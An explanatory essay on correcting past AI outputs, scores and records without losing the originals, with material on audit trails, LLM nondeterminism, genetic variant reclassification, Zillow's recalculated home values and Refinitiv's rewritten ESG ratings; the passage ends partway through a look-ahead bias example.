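# Retrospective updating of AI outputs and records: how to correct the past without losing track of it

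## What it means to update a past output, and what a record is for

Retrospective updating means changing or regenerating an output, score or stored memory from an earlier time. Laboratories do it when they reissue an old genetic test result under newer science, and property websites do it when they recalculate past home values with a new model. AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks) do it when they rewrite the notes they keep between sessions. The usual aim is accuracy, and the new answer is often better, but people may already have acted on the old one. The original output is then also evidence of what the system produced and what people could act on at the time, and a careless update destroys that evidence.

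An invented case makes the problem concrete. A benefits office uses a scoring model to decide applications, and an application needs 50 points to succeed. On 3 March, version 1 of the model scores an application 48, and the office refuses it. In June the office finds that the income figure on the file was wrong and corrects it. By then it has replaced version 1 with version 2, and version 2 gives the corrected application 57. The applicant, an appeal tribunal or an auditor may now want to know four things:

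- What did the system output on 3 March?
- What information did it have at the time?
- What would the present system output for the same application?
- Which answer is right?

The last of these can be read in more than one way. Given the applicant's true income, the 57 looks closer to what the office owed her. But the office may have handled the file properly in March with the figure it had, in which case the 48 was a defensible output from a bad input. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) distinguishes whether a record truthfully reports a decision from whether the decision was correct. A true record of a wrong decision allows a reviewer to find the mistake.

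### Why past outputs change

A past output can change for four reasons, and each has a different bearing on whether the old answer was an error.

Corrected input data is the simplest case. The model worked as designed, but its input was wrong, perhaps because of an error by a clerk or in an employer's payroll feed. If the feed was at fault, it may have caused errors in other files too.

A new model or method treats the same facts differently. A higher score from version 2 does not by itself show that version 1 was wrong. The newer model may be more accurate, or it may only weigh the facts differently.

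New knowledge about the world can also make an old output out of date. Suppose the application listed an illness that doctors in March expected to pass within weeks, and research published in May shows that it usually lasts for years. Nobody mistyped anything, version 1 had no bug, and the output was reasonable given what doctors knew in March.

Changes to an AI agent's memory are the hardest to notice, because the software may merge or replace entries as routine housekeeping, without anyone deciding to revise a past answer. This memory is the text or data that the agent keeps between sessions and reads back later. In *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks*, Pan imagines an agent that issues a wrong refund because its memory lists a customer on an annual plan, when the customer had moved to a monthly plan two weeks before. If the software has since replaced that entry, investigators cannot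 tell whether the agent acted before the correction arrived or retrieved the old entry afterward, and the two faults have different remedies.

In the benefit case, the income figure and the model version both changed, so the nine-point rise alone doesn't show how much each contributed. The office can find out by running version 1 on the corrected income. If the result is 56, the wrong income explains nearly the whole difference, and the office should look for other files with the same data fault. If the result is 49, the applicant would have failed under version 1 even with the right income, and the change of model put her above the passing score. Everyone whom version 1 refused by a point or two would then have reason to ask for a review. A full account would also run version 2 on the old income, since the two versions may weigh income differently. To run these tests, the office must have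 kept version 1 in working order and the old income figure on file.

### Two dates for every fact

Whether the office can answer such questions depends largely on how it stores changes. Overwriting replaces an old value and leaves it unreadable, while superseding marks it as no longer current but keeps it readable.

Beck's *eventual business consistency* gives an everyday example of overwriting. A company stores one address per customer. A customer receives an order while living in Colorado, then moves to California and complains about Californian sales tax on that order. The clerk finds a Californian address in the database, so the tax seems correct. Because the database holds only the current address, the company can't explain or defend the charge.

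Keeping the old address along with the new one is only a partial solution, because every stored fact has two dates. Event time is when the fact was true in the world, and recording time is when the system recorded it. In *Temporal Patterns*, Fowler (2005) calls them "actual" and "record" time, while database specialists often call them "valid" and "transaction" time.

Fowler illustrates this with a payroll. An employee earns $100 a day from 1 January, and the company runs the payroll at that rate on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate had gone up to $211 from 15 February. On 4 April it learns that this was a mistake and that the rate from 15 February was $255. Someone who asks today for the employee's rate on 25 February should be told $255. Someone who asks why the February cheque was so small needs the $100 figure, because the company believed that was the rate when it printed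 the cheque. Someone checking a payment made on 26 March needs the $211 figure, even though it was never the true rate. A question about the rate therefore has to specify both the day the rate applied and the day on which the company held that information.

The benefit case shows why the second date matters. In June an official enters a new income figure in the file. The old figure may already have been wrong on 3 March, which means the office refused the applicant on false data. Or it may have been right in March and changed only when she lost some of her hours in May, which means the office decided correctly on the facts at the time. The June entry looks the same either way, and only the event time shows which happened. The table shows what an investigator can learn from three kinds of store.

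| Question | Store that overwrites | Store that keeps versions, each with its date of entry | Store that keeps event time and recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the system output on 3 March? | Unknown: only the 57 remains | 48 | 48 |
| What information did it have? | Unknown: only the new income remains | The income figure on file in March | The income figure on file in March |
| What would the present system output for the March application? | 57, if the new income applied in March, which the store cannot show | 57, with the same doubt | 57, on the income now known to be true for March |
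| Which answer is right? | No basis for a judgement | Two answers to compare, but no sign whether the old income was false or merely went out of date | All the stored facts that a judgement needs; the judgement itself is still for a person or a rule |

Fowler concedes that a database that handles both dates everywhere is complicated to build, but two of his simplifications carry over well to AI systems. The first is that the recording time never needs editing, because a correction is a new entry with today's recording date and an earlier event date. Altering the recording time would break the integrity of the record, and Fowler can think of no legitimate need for it. The second is that an organisation that mainly wants to explain its old bills may not need the full system, because it can store a detailed trace of each calculation when it makes the calculation. A trace covers only what somebody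 thought to include, so a benefits office that logged the score but not the income would be no better off in June.

### Why running the system again is not enough

For some systems, an office that kept no record of the 48 can regenerate it. If version 1 is a fixed formula, and the office has kept the code and the March figures, a programmer can recompute the score later. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls this "replay" and defines it as evaluating a decision again against the same recorded inputs. Recording the inputs is the hard part, because retrieved documents and tool outputs can be too large or too sensitive to store in full, and some of them change.

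Systems built on a hosted language model, which runs on the provider's machines, are much harder to re-run. According to Pan's *Reproducing an AI Decision Eighteen Months Later*, providers retire a hosted model after roughly 12 to 18 months. Staff keep editing the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. Engineers rebuild the index from which the system retrieves documents, so the passage behind an old answer may no longer exist in the same form, and often nobody logged the settings that control how the model picks its words. These are a practitioner's observations, not survey results, but other work supports them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that commercial providers make silent changes that alter outputs over time, and advises researchers to archive the raw outputs. According to *Model Routing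 as a Trust Problem* (2026), modern services also choose the model version, tools and fallback behaviour while a request is running, so two requests to the same named product may get different answers. A log that holds only the product name doesn't capture these choices, so the paper proposes a "route receipt", a short record of how the provider served each request.

Even if the office has frozen everything, it may not get the same text twice. A language model writes by choosing one token (a word or part of a word) after another, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so identical input should give identical output. In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab tested this on a large open model, Qwen3-235B. Its *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that sending the request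 "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

This happens because computers hold fractional numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. It returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1. A provider's server handles many customers' requests together in batches, and how it divides up the additions depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. So a user's answer can vary with other people's traffic, which a log of that user's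 own prompt and settings will not contain. When two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, even a minute difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

This can be fixed, but the software runs more slowly. When the engineers substituted programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software finished in 26 seconds and an improved version of the repeatable software took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same method to SGLang, a widely used program for running open models. An organisation that hosts its own model can therefore choose repeatability, while a customer of a shared service depends on the provider for it.

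How much the variation matters depends on the case. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature 0 and found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for gpt-4o-mini, a small, older hosted model, and in about 9% for the open model llama3.1-8b. Much of that variation was in wording, since the gpt-4o-mini outputs averaged 0.89 on a scale where 1 means the same vocabulary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined the probabilities that models assign to each token and found that variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A language model that has to write "eligible" or "not eligible" would therefore probably give the same answer every time for clear applications and vary on borderline ones, which are also the ones people appeal.

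Re-running is still the right way to learn what the present system would output, and to separate the effect of a data correction from the effect of a new model. But it cannot show what somebody received. Even if a re-run yields 48, that proves only that the system could have produced 48 in March. The refusal letter is a separate fact, and Pan is right that the output actually served is "the only version that ever affected a real person".

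### What an audit trail must contain

The alternative is to write things down at the time. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system produced or what someone changed, when, by whom or what, and on what basis. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use two invented incidents to work out what it should contain. In one, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later call unsuitable. In the other, a hospital notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results among patients whose visit notes an AI assistant had drafted. Investigators have to establish which model version was live in that channel on that day, with which prompt templates and settings, who had approved it, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, the paper argues, these facts are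 scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

Put together with Pan's list and Brandes's, a usable trail for the refusal of 3 March would hold:

- the output as the applicant received it, with the score of 48, the threshold of 50, the time and a case number;
- the exact model version, as opposed to a product name that may point to a different model next month;
- the inputs as they stood, including the wrong income figure, its source, and the contents of any documents the system retrieved;
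- the prompt and settings, where a language model is involved;
- the rule that turned a score into a refusal, and the person or body with authority to apply it;
- what the refusal does not establish (that the applicant will never qualify, for example), and where she can challenge it;
- every later change, with its event time and recording time, who made it and why.

The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for government AI, suggests that agencies log who modified a system, under what authority and for what reason. Logs for AI agents need to cover more, because agents choose their own steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log an agent's actions, the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

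The office has a reason to keep the wrong income figure on record even after replacing it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supported it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it, as the income figure did when it led to the refusal of the benefit application. If the office deletes the figure as bad data, the file no longer shows why the application was refused. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that data sufficient to replay a decision may not be enough to judge it. The office could reproduce the score of 48 exactly and still not know whether anyone had checked the income, or whether an official had the power to override the score.

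A record can also have every required section and still be blank or false. Brandes took three synthetic decision records and made 164 variants, each with one deliberate defect. Validation against a formal template, the usual automatic check, caught every variant with a missing section and none of the others. It even passed a record whose claim, rule, limits and route of challenge were all blank. Stricter checks catch blanks and contradictions but still pass a false record that is well-formed. Brandes wrote the template and planted the defects, so these results don't give a failure rate for real archives. However, a small sample of real records also had gaps. Of 25 statements that online platforms filed under European law to explain why they had restricted a piece of content, 18 contained no free text on why the content fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements, and Brandes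 checked the grading.

So somebody has to read what the records say and check it against outside evidence, such as a copy that someone else holds. Techniques such as hash chains can reveal a later edit, but they can't show that an entry was false when the office wrote it.

### Who needs the correction, and who needs the old answer

A wrong output should be corrected because it can keep harming the person it concerns. A person whom the office wrongly refused needs the money, and the harm grows each week that the 48 stays in force. Other officials may also consult the file and treat her as ineligible. An organisation that refused to change old outputs in order to keep its archive intact would let that harm continue.

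People who contest or investigate a decision need the old answer to be kept. Brandes explains that American courts review a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time, and distrust reasons that turn up afterwards, partly because litigants would otherwise be chasing a moving target. Overwriting a score creates the same problem. A tribunal that opened the benefit file in July would find an applicant with 57 points and no sign that anything had gone wrong. An auditor counting how often version 1 wrongly refused people would miss every refusal the office had corrected by overwriting, so each correction would make version 1 look more accurate than it was.

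The same person often has both interests. The applicant needs the figure of 57 to receive payments from June onwards. To claim for the months since March, she needs to show that the office refused her on 3 March and which figure it used. Superseding the old answer meets both needs, as long as an official who opens the file sees the current answer, and the old one is clearly labelled with the date and reason for the change.

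How long to keep the superseded material is less clear. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), from the telecommunications agency that advises the US president, favours keeping documentation on an AI system's development and deployment for as long as the system is in use and for some years afterwards. That would cover version 1 well past June. But the more completely a decision record preserves what the office knew in March, the more private information about the applicant it contains, and she may have a legal right to have some of it deleted.

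## Genetic test results that are reissued when the science changes

Genetic testing offers the strongest case for updating past results, because patients and doctors may rely on one result for decades. Some variants of BRCA2 greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and a woman who knows she carries one may choose frequent scans or preventive surgery. If her report still lists the variant as "uncertain", meaning that its effect on risk is unknown, she may have neither. Outdated results can also lead to too much treatment. In one family, seven women had preventive surgery after testing positive for the same BRCA2 variant, then classed as pathogenic (disease-causing). One of them was later notified that the variant had been downgraded to "uncertain".

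People make most of these classifications, using written rules and points. Machine learning supplies some of the evidence.

### How a laboratory classifies a variant

A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence. Laboratories sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. The uncertain class covers variants with anything from a 10% to a 90% probability of causing disease, according to Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026) in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, a statement of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG).

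*Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance in Hereditary Disease Genetic Testing* (Chen, Facio and colleagues, 2023) describes the points system of Invitae, a large commercial laboratory. Each type of evidence earns a fixed number of points on either a pathogenic or a benign scale, and the laboratory totals the two scales separately. A variant that reaches neither 4 pathogenic points nor 3 benign points stays uncertain. The evidence includes whether sick relatives share the variant, the results of laboratory experiments, estimates from prediction software, and how common the variant is. A variant that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare and severe disease.

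A patient's variant stays the same while the evidence about it grows. Observations of patients and their families did the most to move variants out of the uncertain class. Chen and colleagues found such evidence 55 times as often for upgraded variants as for those that stayed uncertain. The strongest evidence of this kind was finding a variant in a sick child but in neither parent.

The standards for classifying variants also change. *Points to consider in the reevaluation and reanalysis of genomic test results* (Deignan, Chung and colleagues, 2019), another ACMG statement, advises laboratories to apply the current standards whenever they re-examine a variant they classified under older ones.

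Old reports can therefore disagree with each other as well as with current knowledge. *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases* re-examined 1,425 variants from heart patients tested between 2012 and 2021. The number classed as "likely pathogenic" fell from 226 to 77, and 342 variants were classed as benign or likely benign after the review. Of the 129 variants that appeared in more than one report, 45 had received at least two different classifications, so two patients with the same variant could have conflicting results.

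### How often results change

An early large study covered 1.45 million people who had hereditary cancer tests at one commercial laboratory between 2006 and 2016. By 2018 the laboratory had issued 59,955 amended reports. It had reclassified 7.7% of the distinct uncertain variants, but many patients shared the same variants, so the changes affected 24.9% of patients' uncertain results. By contrast, only 0.7% of pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants moved to a different clinical category.

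Chen and colleagues later studied a wider range of diseases, using the records of 1,689,845 people whom Invitae tested between September 2014 and September 2022. Of these, 41% had at least one uncertain variant, and nearly a third had no other finding. The laboratory had classed 512,983 distinct variants as uncertain and later reclassified 37,699 of them (7.3%), a change that affected 163,977 people. About 80% of the reclassified variants moved down to benign or likely benign, after an average of 31 months. The other 20% moved up, after an average of 22 months, which affected 17,206 people.

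The 7.3% doesn't measure how many uncertain results are out of date, because a variant keeps its class until someone reassesses it. *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting* (Hahn, 2024) covers patients of hereditary cancer clinics in Ontario. Only 23.7% of their variants were ever reassessed, and 7.2% of all their variants changed class. About three in ten reassessed variants therefore changed class, although laboratories may have started with the variants most likely to change.

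Many of these changes should make little difference to treatment. The American Society of Breast Surgeons advises, in its *Consensus Guidelines on Genetic Testing for Hereditary Breast Cancer*, that doctors base no treatment or risk plan on an uncertain variant. If they follow this advice, a later change to "benign" removes a worry without changing the plan. *Comparison of The Results of Sponsored Genetic Testing Panels for Inherited Retinal Diseases* found that 52 of 59 amendments from Invitae left the patient's overall result unchanged. Invitae averaged 0.54 amendments per patient, while a second laboratory issued only 3 in total, an average of 0.03, so a patient's chance of an update may depend heavily on which laboratory did the test.

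The medical case for updating rests mainly on the upgrades and on the rare firm results that turn out to be wrong. *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management of patients at risk for hereditary breast cancer?* reports that 13 uncertain BRCA variants were upgraded to pathogenic or likely pathogenic among 3,544 breast and ovarian cancer patients. This affected 31 patients, and doctors offered relatives with the same variant high-risk surveillance or other suitable care.

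### One variant in one patient's file

In this invented example, a laboratory finds a BRCA2 variant in 2021 in the DNA of a patient whose mother and aunt both had breast cancer. The thresholds in the table are Invitae's, but the dates and scores are made up.

| Date | Laboratory's classification | What doctor and patient decide | What the file should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2021 | Uncertain: 2.5 pathogenic points | The doctor plans her screening from her family history alone | The first report, with the evidence, the points and the version of the rules; the doctor's plan |
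| 4 September 2023 | Likely pathogenic: 4.5 points, after an experiment and tests on sick relatives | Nothing yet, because the patient doesn't know | The first report; an amended report that names the one it supersedes and gives the new evidence; the date on which the laboratory told the doctor |
| 2 October 2023 | No change | The doctor tells the patient, and she chooses yearly MRI scans | Both reports; the date of the conversation, what the doctor said and what she chose |
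| 16 February 2026 | Uncertain again: 3.5 points, because other researchers could not repeat the experiment | They discuss whether to continue the scans | All three reports; the reason for the second change; the new decision |

Repeated changes like these happen. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* followed 1,743 people who had cancer gene tests at two sites in California. Laboratories reclassified 315 of these people's 1,816 variants, 51 of them more than once. The changes came between 63 days and 20.2 years after the first classification. In the invented case, a file that kept only the first and latest reports would have lost the middle one, which led to the scans.

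If the laboratory had overwritten the first report in 2023 instead of superseding it, the file would show a likely pathogenic variant beside a test date of May 2021. A later reader could conclude that the doctor had ignored a known risk for more than two years. Overwriting the report again in 2026 would make the MRI scans look unjustified, along with any surgery the patient had chosen.

Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a laboratory that detects an error in a reported result must promptly notify whoever ordered the test, issue a corrected report and keep copies of both the original and the corrected report. But the rule covers "errors", and a laboratory could argue that it doesn't apply to the May 2021 report, which was a fair reading of the evidence at the time.

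The *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing in hereditary breast and ovarian cancer*, from the European Molecular Genetics Quality Network, require a laboratory to assess whether to reissue a report when a variant's new classification changes the report's clinical meaning. Any reissued report must state clearly that it is an update and supersedes the earlier one.

### What software does and what people decide

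Deignan and colleagues distinguish checking whether a variant on an old report still belongs in its class from reanalysing a whole case, in which the laboratory goes back through all the variants in a patient's stored DNA data, including those it never reported. Reanalysis matters most for people with a suspected rare disease whose first test found no cause. It is slow work for human analysts, so most stored data is never reanalysed.

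Talos, an open-source program built by researchers in Australia and the United States with Microsoft, automates the search. It applies configurable rules, according to its documentation, Population Genomics' *Talos*, so it is more like a filter than a language model. On each run it compares a patient's stored variants with two public databases. PanelApp Australia lists which genes cause which diseases, and ClinVar collects laboratories' classifications of individual variants. Talos then flags the few variants that fit the patient's family and, where the data exists, the symptoms. On later runs it returns only variants whose evidence has changed.

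Microsoft's *Talos*, the developers' 2026 account, reports results for 4,735 people whose earlier tests had found no diagnosis. Reanalysis led to 241 new diagnoses in 238 of them, a yield of 5.1%. Accredited laboratories confirmed all the likely causes as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. New links between genes and diseases accounted for 32% of the diagnoses, new evidence about particular variants for 22%, and better filtering and analysis for 45%. Some patients in this last group had types of variant that the first analysis had not covered, and for others the analysts had set the symptom filters too narrowly. In such cases the first test may have missed something it could have found at the time, and only a record of the original settings would show this.

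The review load was small. In a validation on families that experts had already analysed by hand, Talos flagged a median of 1.3 candidate variants per family and found 90% of the diagnoses within its scope. Those figures come from trios (a patient and both parents). Most of the 4,735 patients had no parental data, which makes it harder to rule variants out, so their first pass may have taken more work per patient. The developers then ran the program monthly for 29 cycles, and analysts had about one new variant to review for every 200 patients. Diagnoses came an average of 32 days after the new evidence became public. Keeping the list short meant that Talos missed about a tenth of the diagnoses within its scope in the validation, so a month without a flag doesn't prove that an old negative result is still right.

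Victorian Clinical Genetics Services, an Australian laboratory, now uses Talos every month to reanalyse the data of eligible undiagnosed patients from 2019 onwards, according to its *Automated reanalysis using Talos*. The reanalysis is free, and patients are included unless they opt out. Staff discuss any new finding with the team that referred the patient before issuing an amended report. The monthly run uses only the clinical information from the original request, so if a child has since developed seizures, for example, a clinician has to request a manual reanalysis, for which the laboratory charges a fee.

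Boston Children's Hospital also has people review the software's results before any reach a patient. *Scaling genomic reanalysis to unlock diagnoses and transform rare disease care* describes how a bioinformatician first checks the variants that an algorithm selects. A licensed genetic counsellor or a trained curator with a doctorate then reviews the remaining variants against the literature and the classification criteria.

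Machine learning can also help to classify individual variants. *Scalable approaches for generating, validating and incorporating data from high-throughput functional assays* describes predictive models that use data from experiments on cells. When the researchers added the predictions to the evidence for 3,474 uncertain variants, 436 changed class, 127 of them upwards. A prediction could add at most 2.5 points on either of Invitae's scales, which is too few to move a variant out of the uncertain class without other evidence.

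Without such a limit, a model could change far more results. *A machine learning framework for predictive interpretation of variants of uncertain significance in hereditary cancer* applied a classifier to 40,894 uncertain variants from ClinVar and labelled 47.4% of them pathogenic or likely pathogenic. In clinical practice, most reclassified uncertain variants are downgraded toward benign, 75% to 95% of them according to Mighton and colleagues. The paper attributes its high figure to the kind of patients whose variants reach ClinVar, but patients in the clinical studies came for similar tests. A laboratory that copied these labels into its reports would probably give many people a false alarm, so the labels are better treated as leads for a geneticist to check.

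### Who must look again, and who must tell the patient

In most places, reanalysis still depends on someone asking for it. According to *Genomics workforce views on automating genomic reanalysis* (2026), it often happens only when a patient gets a new referral or a clinician prompts the laboratory.

Nobody wants sole responsibility, for good reasons. The laboratory is best placed to notice new evidence, but Deignan and colleagues point out that payment for reviewing earlier results is inadequate, and they consider routine review of a laboratory's whole database impractical. The doctor knows the patient but has little time and may not follow genetics. The patient has the most at stake but can't be expected to know when the science has changed.

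The ACMG statement *Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results* (David, Best and colleagues, 2019) describes re-contact as a shared responsibility. The laboratory informs the doctor who ordered the test, the doctor makes "reasonable efforts" to reach the patient, and the patient keeps contact details up to date. The statement recognises an ethical obligation at least to attempt contact when the new result could meaningfully alter care, but it found no clear legal duty. It also tells doctors to warn patients that the doctor cannot promise to contact them about a revised result unless they get in touch first.

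In *Reclassification of Genetic Test Results*, Clayton (2021) describes growing support for giving physicians an ethical and legal duty to reinterpret results and re-contact patients, but considers the question unresolved. The ACMG has so far used softer language. It reaffirmed its reanalysis statement in January 2024 (Reddi, Avenarius and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*), and in 2026 Mighton and colleagues wrote only that laboratories are "encouraged" to update reports. For laboratories that can't update everything, Mighton and colleagues give first priority to firm results that have become uncertain or reversed, because nobody expects those to change. Uncertain variants that become benign or pathogenic come second.

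Automation weakens the argument that reanalysis costs too much to be a duty. Microsoft estimates that a monthly Talos run costs a few cents per cohort, although staff still have to review the findings. David and colleagues expected that legal requirements might change as re-contact became easier. But patients can still be hard to find, and cheap reanalysis will produce more results to tell them about.

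Contact often fails because patients move and doctors retire or change jobs. Deignan and colleagues want every laboratory to have a policy on who receives an updated report when the ordering doctor is no longer involved, but they don't say who that should be. David and colleagues don't define "reasonable efforts", so each clinic has to decide how many letters or calls are enough. A patient who isn't reached still has the old report and may keep making decisions based on it.

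The clinic can at least record each attempt, with its date, the address or number used and the outcome. Patients have a right to decline re-contact, and the file should distinguish those who declined from those the clinic never reached. If the invented patient had moved house in 2023, an amended report in her file would show that the laboratory knew of the risk in September, but not that she knew of it.

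## Scores recalculated for past years: home values, ESG ratings and teacher ratings

A genetics laboratory usually amends one patient's report at a time and informs a doctor. A company that publishes scores can recalculate millions of past values overnight, and the people who relied on the old ones may never notice. Companies usually do this to keep the scores consistent over time. Readers use monthly or yearly scores to see a trend, and if the publisher changes its method in June, the series jumps in June even if nothing it measures has changed. Recalculating the earlier values with the new method removes the jump, but it also fills the series with values that nobody saw at the time.

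The recalculated series is better for following a trend, but only the old values can explain what people did at the time, as with the refused benefit application. The property website Zillow recalculated its past home values and announced the change. The ratings firm Refinitiv announced one large revision but made many smaller changes without notice. The Houston school district refused to recalculate one teacher's score in isolation.

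### Zillow's home values

Zillow publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of market value, for most American homes. In June 2011 the company switched to its third algorithm since the site's launch in 2006, a system of more than 1.2 million statistical and machine learning models. According to Zillow's *Upgrading the Zestimate*, the new algorithm covered 97 million homes, up from 72 million. Its median error was 8.5%, down from 12.7%, so half of its estimates fell within 8.5% of the home's sale price.

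In the same announcement, Zillow said it had recomputed its past estimates back to January 2006 and planned to go back to 1996 later. It had recomputed them nationally only once before, when it released its second algorithm in January 2008. The system built, used and discarded its models three times a week, so to recover an old estimate it had not saved, Zillow would have had to rebuild the old models from archived data.

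Zillow calculates its error figures by comparing each sale price with the last estimate before the sale, so a home sold on 15 February might be matched with an estimate from 12 February. An estimate from after the sale could already reflect the price and would look far too accurate. The two error figures cover sales from January to March 2011, when the new algorithm was not yet on the site. The 8.5% must therefore come from running the new algorithm on older data, and the comparison is fair only if Zillow kept later sales out of that run.

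Gray (2011), in *Zillow Rewrites Home Price History, Invalidates Old Data*, describes how the change affected the record for his own house. He received weekly emails from the personal finance service Mint.com that included the house's Zestimate, and the ones he kept showed eight consecutive falls. He had complained on Twitter of a drop of $67,000, almost 10%, in under three months. On 13 June the history on Zillow's site changed, and the chart for the same year was now nearly flat, with about $20,000 between its highest and lowest points. On its help page at the time, which Gray quotes, Zillow justified the change by citing better "historical accuracy" as well as better current estimates.

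The flat line may well have been more accurate, since the new algorithm had a smaller median error nationally, though that doesn't show that it was right about one house. But Gray had spent the spring believing he was losing money. If he had accepted a low offer in May because of the falling estimates, anyone who looked at the new chart in July would have found his decision hard to understand. The evidence that explained it survived in his email because he happened to have kept it.

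Sellers appear to act on these numbers. Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, collected the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. An attractive house will have a high estimate and a high asking price even if the seller never looks at Zillow, so they used three algorithm updates in 2019 that changed the estimates abruptly while the houses stayed the same. A 1% higher Zestimate before listing raised the asking price by about 0.73%, or by 0.58% when they looked only at homes listed within about a month of an update. Once the asking price was set, a further 1% on the Zestimate added only 0.08% to the sale price.

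Zillow says the Zestimate "does not set or influence a home's list price". The results from the three cities contradict this, assuming sellers did not change how they valued bedrooms or floor space just when Zillow changed its algorithm. That assumption seems safe over a few weeks. Fu and colleagues also found that Zillow feeds asking and sale prices back into later estimates, though their simulations suggest that errors in this loop fade instead of growing.

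The researchers had to save the pages themselves because Zillow's "Zestimate history" chart would have misled them. Fu and colleagues explain that Zillow draws the chart by running its latest algorithm on old data, so a past value on it can differ greatly from the one a seller saw. Most earlier studies of how the Zestimate affects prices relied on these charts, so they measured how people responded to numbers they may never have seen.

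In the researchers' copies, Zillow's past values changed with the algorithm updates of April and October 2019, but not noticeably with the one in June. A chart viewed that August therefore probably joined values from two algorithms, and a step in the line around June could have come from the change of algorithm instead of the housing market.

Zillow still does this. Its current help page, *What is a Zestimate?*, explains that the company occasionally recalculates past values when it makes major improvements, but not with every release. The page also says that historical estimates use only information from before their date, so a sale in 2019 can't influence a Zestimate for 2018. Hindsight can still enter in a milder form through the model's design, because engineers choose a new algorithm partly for how well it would have predicted recent sales. An estimate for 2018 from a later algorithm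 may therefore benefit from what engineers learned after 2018, even if it uses no later sales.

Zillow uses more hindsight in its regional price index. According to *Revisions to the ZHVI Methodology (2013)*, when later sales show that Zestimates were systematically too high or too low, the company adjusts the median values behind the index. The same revision also handled foreclosures better and raised the figure for Sacramento from $284,500 to $300,000.

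### Refinitiv's ESG ratings

ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, and fund managers use them to choose shares. Refinitiv, now part of the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), sells one of the best-known sets. It collects data such as carbon emissions and board membership, then combines them into a score from 0 to 100 using a formula, not an AI system. The score is a percentile rank, so it depends on how a firm compares with others in its industry on environmental and social matters, and with others in its country on governance.

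Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021), in *Is History Repeating Itself?*, measured the changes by comparing two copies of the database, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. Both copies covered the same firms from 2011 to 2017, for a total of 29,828 firm-years (one firm's score for one year). In a summary of an earlier version of the research, *Rewriting History II*, they report that every score differed between the copies, with 87% lower and 13% higher in the later one. The median score fell by 18%, and the median environmental score by 44%.

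Much of the difference came from a revision that Refinitiv told subscribers about on 6 March 2020, put into effect on 6 April and announced in a press release on 15 April. Refinitiv introduced new weights that reflected how much each measure mattered in each industry. It also changed the score for a firm that had not disclosed the answer to a yes-or-no question. Such a firm had previously received 0.5, as the benefit of the doubt, but now received 0, to encourage disclosure. Refinitiv applied both changes to past years as well, so a firm could lose points for not disclosing an answer in 2011, when the scoring was more lenient.

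The ranking of firms also changed, which matters more than a uniform fall would have, because investors care mainly about which firms rank highest. Only 70% of the firm-years in the top decile of the old scores stayed there in the new ones, and 16% of all firm-years moved by two deciles or more. A fund manager who chose the top decile for 2015 would have bought a noticeably different set of companies depending on when she downloaded the scores.

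The researchers then tested whether firms with higher combined environmental and social scores had higher stock returns over a later twelve-month period, allowing for differences in size, debt, industry and other factors. The tests on the 2018 and 2020 copies used the same firms and share prices, and differed only in the scores. In the 2018 copy, higher scores had no detectable link with returns. In the 2020 copy, shares in a firm that scored one standard deviation higher (a typical distance from the average) returned 0.94 percentage points more a year, a statistically significant difference.

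Berg and colleagues got a similar result when they studied the early months of the Covid-19 pandemic, comparing large American companies with high and low scores before and after 24 February 2020. They found no evidence that the high scorers had done better in the crisis when they used the old scores, but strong evidence when they used the rewritten ones. The estimated effect was three to ten times as large with the rewritten scores.

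### Look-ahead bias

These results matter because investors test new strategies on old data. In a backtest, an analyst applies a rule such as "buy the firms with the best ESG scores" to past years and calculates what it would have earned. The test has look-ahead bias if it uses information that nobody had at the time of the simulated purchase. Rewritten scores can easily cause this bias because the database still labels them with the original year.

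In this invented example, a ratings firm publishes scores for 2016 early in 2017. The strategy is to buy shares in the two highest-scoring firms and hold them for a year. In 2020 the ratings firm rewrites the 2016 scores.

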